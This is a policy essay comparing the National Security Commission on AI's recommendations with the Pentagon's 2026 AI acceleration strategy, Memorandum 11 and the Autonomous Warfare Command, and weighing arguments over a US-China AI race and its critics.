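The two differ more over testing. The commissioners' motto in the NSCAI draft, "be quick, but don't hurry", came from the basketball coach John Wooden. They wrote that all AI systems need rigorous testing and safeguards, because a system may behave differently in the field than in a test. They gave a chapter to "justified confidence", which means trusting a system only as far as the evidence about it allows. One reason was practical: operators will not use a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict, so rushing a system may delay its adoption.

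Hegseth also wanted evidence, but mainly from actual use. His strategy calls for giving operators tools, collecting their reactions within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This can expose faults that a laboratory would miss, but it works less well for rare and serious faults, which may not appear in a few days of use and may cause harm when they do. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Barrier Removal Board's powers extend to testing rules as well as contracting and hiring.

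The commission and Hegseth also differ on responsible AI. The commission asked national security agencies to appoint senior officials for it. Hegseth told commanders to appoint leads for integrating AI into warfighting, and his passage on responsible AI is about removing ideological "tuning" from models and removing vendors' limits from contracts.

In the strategy's most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the aims its designers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, its usual sense in a bureaucracy. If he meant the technical sense, he was accepting that some military AI would not reliably do what its users want. The commission's draft also counted delay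 as a danger to the next generation of Americans, but it did not rank that danger above all others.

The strategy measures success by how quickly systems are deployed, how much people use them, and how they affect missions. Usage and mission effects will largely decide which systems keep their funding. Mission effects are closer to battlefield results than anything in the definition of AI-ready. Usage is a weaker measure, because staff may use a tool often only because their superiors expect it.

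### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" rule bears on the central question in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to drop two contract limits that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. This account comes from *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations by Nguyen and Horowitz, both former national security officials.

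On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of advanced AI vendors it allows on its most classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Having eight vendors makes the military less vulnerable to a dispute with any one of them. But Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon did not expand its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match.

The commission's definition of readiness required access to software, but it did not anticipate that the outside companies whose models the Pentagon now depends on might object to how it uses them. Nguyen argues that the dispute leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set limits on use. Horowitz asks what the country gains if it loses the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

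### Memorandum 11

A month after the expansion, Trump made the government's side of the argument presidential policy. Memorandum 11 requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system the agencies depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also replaced Biden's directive on the same subject.

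Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source systems to national security work. Assurance means making sure AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operates within the law. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to carry out assurance and directs no money to it. The memorandum partly addresses the first objection by giving the director of national intelligence, the secretary of defense and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint strategy for risk management and assurance. It set the same deadline for standard testing methods. But no single office has the job of running the tests or the power to stop a system that fails them. The plans for a new AI test range depend on money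 that Congress has yet to appropriate. Kane and Chaudhry also blame the memorandum for the one-month deadline for new models, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy. The only timing for access in the memorandum's public text is "without delay".

Observers disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents it as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for new technologies, found more continuity than change, since experts from both parties had long wanted human commanders to be accountable for AI. He doubted whether this administration would carry the policy out. Nguyen thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements, and noted that it moved testing from a civilian standards body into the national security agencies. EPIC,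 the privacy group that had sued the commission, dismissed the language on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

### Can evaluation keep pace?

The Pentagon argues for speed because a force that takes a year to approve a model will always fight with old software if companies release much better ones every few months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has therefore told it to match the companies' speed, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*. He has also argued that the Pentagon used too little AI in the past. Speed can also improve safety, because a newer model is often more reliable than the one it replaces. Even Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

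They complain that it removed the old system without building a new one. Earlier military AI did one task and stayed the same after approval, so a single round of testing could be enough. A language model does many tasks, its reliability varies greatly between them, and its maker keeps changing it. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Models have improved a great deal since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The width of the range is more useful, because leading models differed so much on the same kind of task that testers cannot assume one vendor's model is as reliable as another's.

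The 30-day rule makes the testers' problem worse. If each of the eight vendors released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have to examine 32 models a year. Any evaluation that took longer than three months would end after the next model had come out. Testers could reduce the load by checking only what had changed or by automating much of the work, but both would require the investment that Kane and Chaudhry find missing.

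Some critics work inside the military's own institutions. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University, writing in a personal capacity, accept that AI can make operations faster and more effective, but warn that competitive pressure can make institutions less tolerant of deep evaluation and debate.

The strategy's first results do not settle the argument. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations and had made no statement on the status of the seven projects. Hegseth had asked for progress reports to go to senior officials, not the public, so some work may be further along than outsiders can see. But the public has little information for judging the strategy by its own standard, speed.

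### The Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over buying and careers that usually belong to the army, navy and other services. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, not the superiority of any one type of drone. This is close to the commission's view that organisation matters more than equipment, but the command's mission also includes "winning the cost exchange", which depends on having many cheap machines.

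A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders intend to judge success by how quickly a problem at the front gets a solution that the forces can field at scale, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

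The command does not yet exist. According to a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working capability by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It needs legislation to create the command in full, but if Congress does not act, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has. There is some support in the Senate, where the Armed Services Committee included a similar command in its defence bill in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The start-up money is less certain because it is supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

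Critics expect waste and weak testing. Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense told Turse (*Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, 2026) that the command's purpose was to cut out oversight by sending untested autonomous weapons into combat. The charge has some basis, since Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields where feasible. But the Pentagon has published few details of the command's rules, so it is too early to know what checks would remain.

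In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of the technologies the armed forces will need in future wars, including AI, robotics and biotechnology. Its directors are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives. Turse objects that the project puts defence contractors in charge of planning what the military will need, a stronger version of the complaint about technology executives on the commission. The commission had more than two years and members nominated by both parties, whereas Meridian has 120 days. Its findings are due by 28 January 2027, in a public report with a classified annex, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America’s future wars*.

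## The argument that the United States must win an AI competition

"We should embrace the AI competition," Schmidt and Work wrote in their opening letter. Together with the executive summary, the letter makes this argument:

1. Advances in AI build on one another, so a country that gets ahead gains first-mover advantages, meaning lasting benefits from being first.
2. China is "organized, resourced, and determined" to lead, and could overtake the United States within a decade.
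3. The leading country's values will shape how people use AI.
4. Competition speeds up innovation.
5. The United States should therefore embrace the competition and organise to win it.

The commissioners did not want to cut all ties with China. Klein, in the South China Morning Post, quoted their view that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* recommends "targeted disentanglement", meaning loosening ties only in key sectors.

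### The limits the commission accepted and the one it rejected

The commissioners also wanted to limit the most dangerous parts of the rivalry. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they asked the United States to declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They wanted talks with both countries on how AI affects stability in a crisis, and common standards with allies for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons.

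The commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. It believed that a well-tested weapon, used on a human commander's authority, can comply with the laws of war, and it doubted that rivals would keep their word. Information Age quotes the prediction in the January 2021 draft that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so that a treaty would mainly constrain law-abiding countries. A reply to the commission in Just Security called for measures short of a ban, with strict limits on the types of autonomous weapon and the situations in which forces use them, and with people able to intervene and switch them off.

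Nobody can verify the nuclear pledge either, yet the commissioners thought it worth having. They called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. But the problem they described is closer to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. A state that trusts its rivals not to automate nuclear launches has less reason to automate its own, and an unverified promise can therefore help. Such a promise achieves little in a true prisoner's dilemma. The commissioners saw a weapons ban in roughly those terms, since a state that cheated would gain an advantage in battle.

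China later made the pledge. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such agreement between the two countries, and China had previously resisted a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The Trump administration reaffirmed the American position in May 2026.

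The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (July 2026) finds no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the pledge's principle into practice. The commission favoured using AI in early warning, so a president could make the decision to use nuclear weapons but still base it on a machine's assessment. In 2026 Washington and Beijing were considering wider official talks on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

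### Does the first mover win?

NSCAI asserts in its executive summary that AI confers "significant first-mover advantages" but does not say how long they last. Its January 2021 draft points against this claim, observing that the best adopters of new military technology, not the best inventors, have gained most from it. The history of electricity in *Engines of Power* supports the draft's observation.

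A much stronger version of the premise has become popular since 2021. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". It assumes that AI will be able to do most of the work of AI research. Each improvement would then bring the next one sooner, so a country with a small lead would pull away. That country would use its better AI to design weapons and run factories, until it could easily disarm its rivals.

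How much a head start matters depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that China follows the same path as the United States, three months later. If AI capability doubles every year, the United States is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. If capability doubles every month, the factor is 2³ = 8. A three-month lead is decisive only if progress becomes extremely fast and the United States can turn its advantage into usable weapons before China reaches the same capability.

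*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of such an acceleration are arguably visible, because AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. But it also reports sceptics' objections that new ideas must still get through procurement and production, and that espionage could make any lead short-lived. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

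The commission set aside the prospect of human-level machines in 2019, so its premise requires only that being early brings ordinary benefits, such as data, talent and customers. These benefits are more plausible than those of building human-level machines first, but a rival could erode them more easily. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

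### How close China is

In 2017, China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The commission forecast that China could surpass the United States by about 2031.

Chinese companies' models are close behind American ones in quality. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, both released in 2024, had matched the performance of leading Western models. They also credited DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot with setting the global standard for open-weight models, often called open-source, which anyone can download and run. The Lowy Institute commentary describes a gap that narrows and widens slightly.

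Comparisons of models usually rest on benchmark scores, which do not measure how well an army or a factory can use a model. These comparisons also leave out models that laboratories have not released.

China is much further behind in money and advanced chips. Transformer reports that the Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. These sums cover individual companies and don't measure each country's total computing power or how efficiently engineers use it. Chinese companies have evidently produced models close to the best for far less money, though computing power may matter more if AI takes over most AI research.

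Whether China is "organized" to win depends on which competition is meant. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power into a central project, and has instead organised itself to spread AI through the economy.

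*Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, argues that China's open models and its dominance in manufacturing reinforce each other, because cheap models make it easier to use AI in factories, logistics and robots. If the countries that adopt AI most effectively gain the most, then China could win much of what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence feared the United States would lose, even if China never has the best model.

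### Values and innovation

Schmidt and Work described the AI competition as "also a values competition" and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. Their argument assumes that the leader's values spread, but a country that is behind can also have influence if its products are cheap and good enough. The Lowy Institute notes that Chinese open-weight models have found customers overseas, sometimes including American technology companies. Many of these models censor politically sensitive topics, though users can retrain a model they have downloaded, so its maker's values may not survive.

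An American lead would not guarantee democratic uses of AI either. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about domestic mass surveillance, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Schmidt and Work partly accepted this point, writing that nobody should take for granted that technology will strengthen democracy and asking for standards that protect privacy.

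The premise about innovation is plausible, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Competition speeds up both competitors, so the benefits of having a rival don't give the United States reason to expect to win. Much of the pressure also comes from inside the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

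Some ways of competing could slow research. The commissioners wanted to attract more foreign talent but also to tighten visa vetting to limit problematic research collaborations. An article in The Nation expressed doubt that officials could carry out such measures without systematic discrimination against Chinese scholars. It also warned that universities would become outposts of the Pentagon and that military projects would take money from medical research.

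### What would count as winning?

Later official statements described the competition in stronger terms. In 2024, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and cautioned allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, says in its first line that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

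The Manhattan Project proposal had little immediate effect. *The Manhattan Trap* found in January 2025 that most American politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which is closer to what the commission had recommended. But officials have since defined "winning" in ways that lead to opposite policies. Senior Biden officials wanted to reach AGI before China and restricted its access to advanced chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

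The commission set some specific goals, such as keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. But it named no point at which the whole competition would be over. Without one, officials can use the demand to win to justify almost any level of spending, and can treat any lead as too small.

### The critics

The security scholar Michael Klare (2021) objected to the commission's worldview before it had approved the final text. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, he found "a distinct Cold War character" in its treatment of AI as the factor that would decide future wars. The Cold War comparison is a reason for caution, because the "missile gap" that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s turned out not to exist.

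Klare also reported that arms control experts who met the commission's representatives in November 2020 feared that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, a battle could move faster than people could understand it and lead to the unintended use of nuclear weapons. They proposed automated "tripwires" that would stop a system from escalating without human approval. Klare credited the commission with adopting their recommendations "in one form or another". But Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races" (*U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, carried in Lincoln Daily News).

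Ó hÉigeartaigh questions whether the race exists. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. An article in Transformer, based on research he co-wrote, gives an early example from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch.

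This criticism damages the texts of 2024 and 2025 more than the commission's case, which was based on China's published plan to lead in AI generally. The commission still contributed to the story. Transformer traces some of the work behind the chip export controls of October 2022 to a small group of officials that included the former commissioner Jason Matheny.

Abiri argues that the way politicians and companies use the race leads to a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules now to win and expects to restore order afterwards. This makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and the extra speed brings more security than the missing safeguards would have. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. Senator Ted Cruz argued the opposing case in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style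 regulations".

The commissioners wanted rigorous testing and did not propose giving it up for speed. But anyone who accepts that losing would be a national disaster will find it hard to defend a rule that causes a delay of even a few months. By January 2026 Hegseth had concluded that "speed wins", in a passage that Lawfare quotes.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a type of weapon. They accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) adds that describing AI competition as a contest between two powers leaves out the strategies of every other country.

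### How a story about a race could start one

Even a mistaken belief in a race could produce one, by the following steps:

1. American officials announce that China is racing for AI that would let it dominate the world.
2. They restrict exports to China, spend more on military AI and remove rules that might slow American companies.
3. Chinese officials cannot tell whether these measures are defensive, so they prepare for an American attempt at lasting dominance.
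4. They speed up their own programme, and Chinese experts who favour caution lose influence.
5. American officials take the Chinese response as proof that they were right, and both countries leave less time for safety.

Political scientists call the middle steps a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe. The evidence for the early steps is good, although the sale of H200 chips shows that American policy has been inconsistent. The evidence for the fourth step is thin. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a single remark at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's first line had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, wrote in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

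### Replies to the critics

Chinese leaders were using competitive language before the commission existed. The 2030 target dates from 2017, and in October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, as Abiri records. Chinese military writers have developed a theory of "intelligentized" war, in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and logistics, and China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Milder American language would probably not have stopped this work. The work is evidence of military competition, but it is little help in judging whether Beijing is racing to build superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes a real and "barely controlled" race between two superpowers, which is a stronger claim than the commission's defenders need.

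A harder objection for the critics is that restraint by one country may only give the lead to a less careful one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for safety work at the critical moment. This is a serious argument, but it requires a lead long enough for that work, and Chinese laboratories may follow too closely. Rendall and colleagues add that it assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would choose to slow down.

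The objection also applies more to some kinds of restraint than to others. A country that stops its AI research while others continue may fall behind, but one that shares a method for keeping AI under control loses little, because no state benefits when a rival's system escapes control. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

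### Schmidt's later position

In 2025 Schmidt opposed the most ambitious version of the race, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Wang was an unlikely co-author because he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that January telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that rivals would try to stop one country from building the means to dominate them. It also warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

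"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz explains, each power would be able to attack the others' critical AI infrastructure, and this threat could deter any of them from seeking dominance through superintelligence. The other parts of the strategy are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthening American competitiveness. Schmidt, a co-author, therefore still wanted the United States to compete, but he had given up the idea that it could safely try for a monopoly.

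Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would always work. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over data centres that appear harmless. Deterrence of this kind also requires each government to know when the other is getting close. Schmidt and his co-authors had argued in *The Age of AI* that AI makes this hard to judge.
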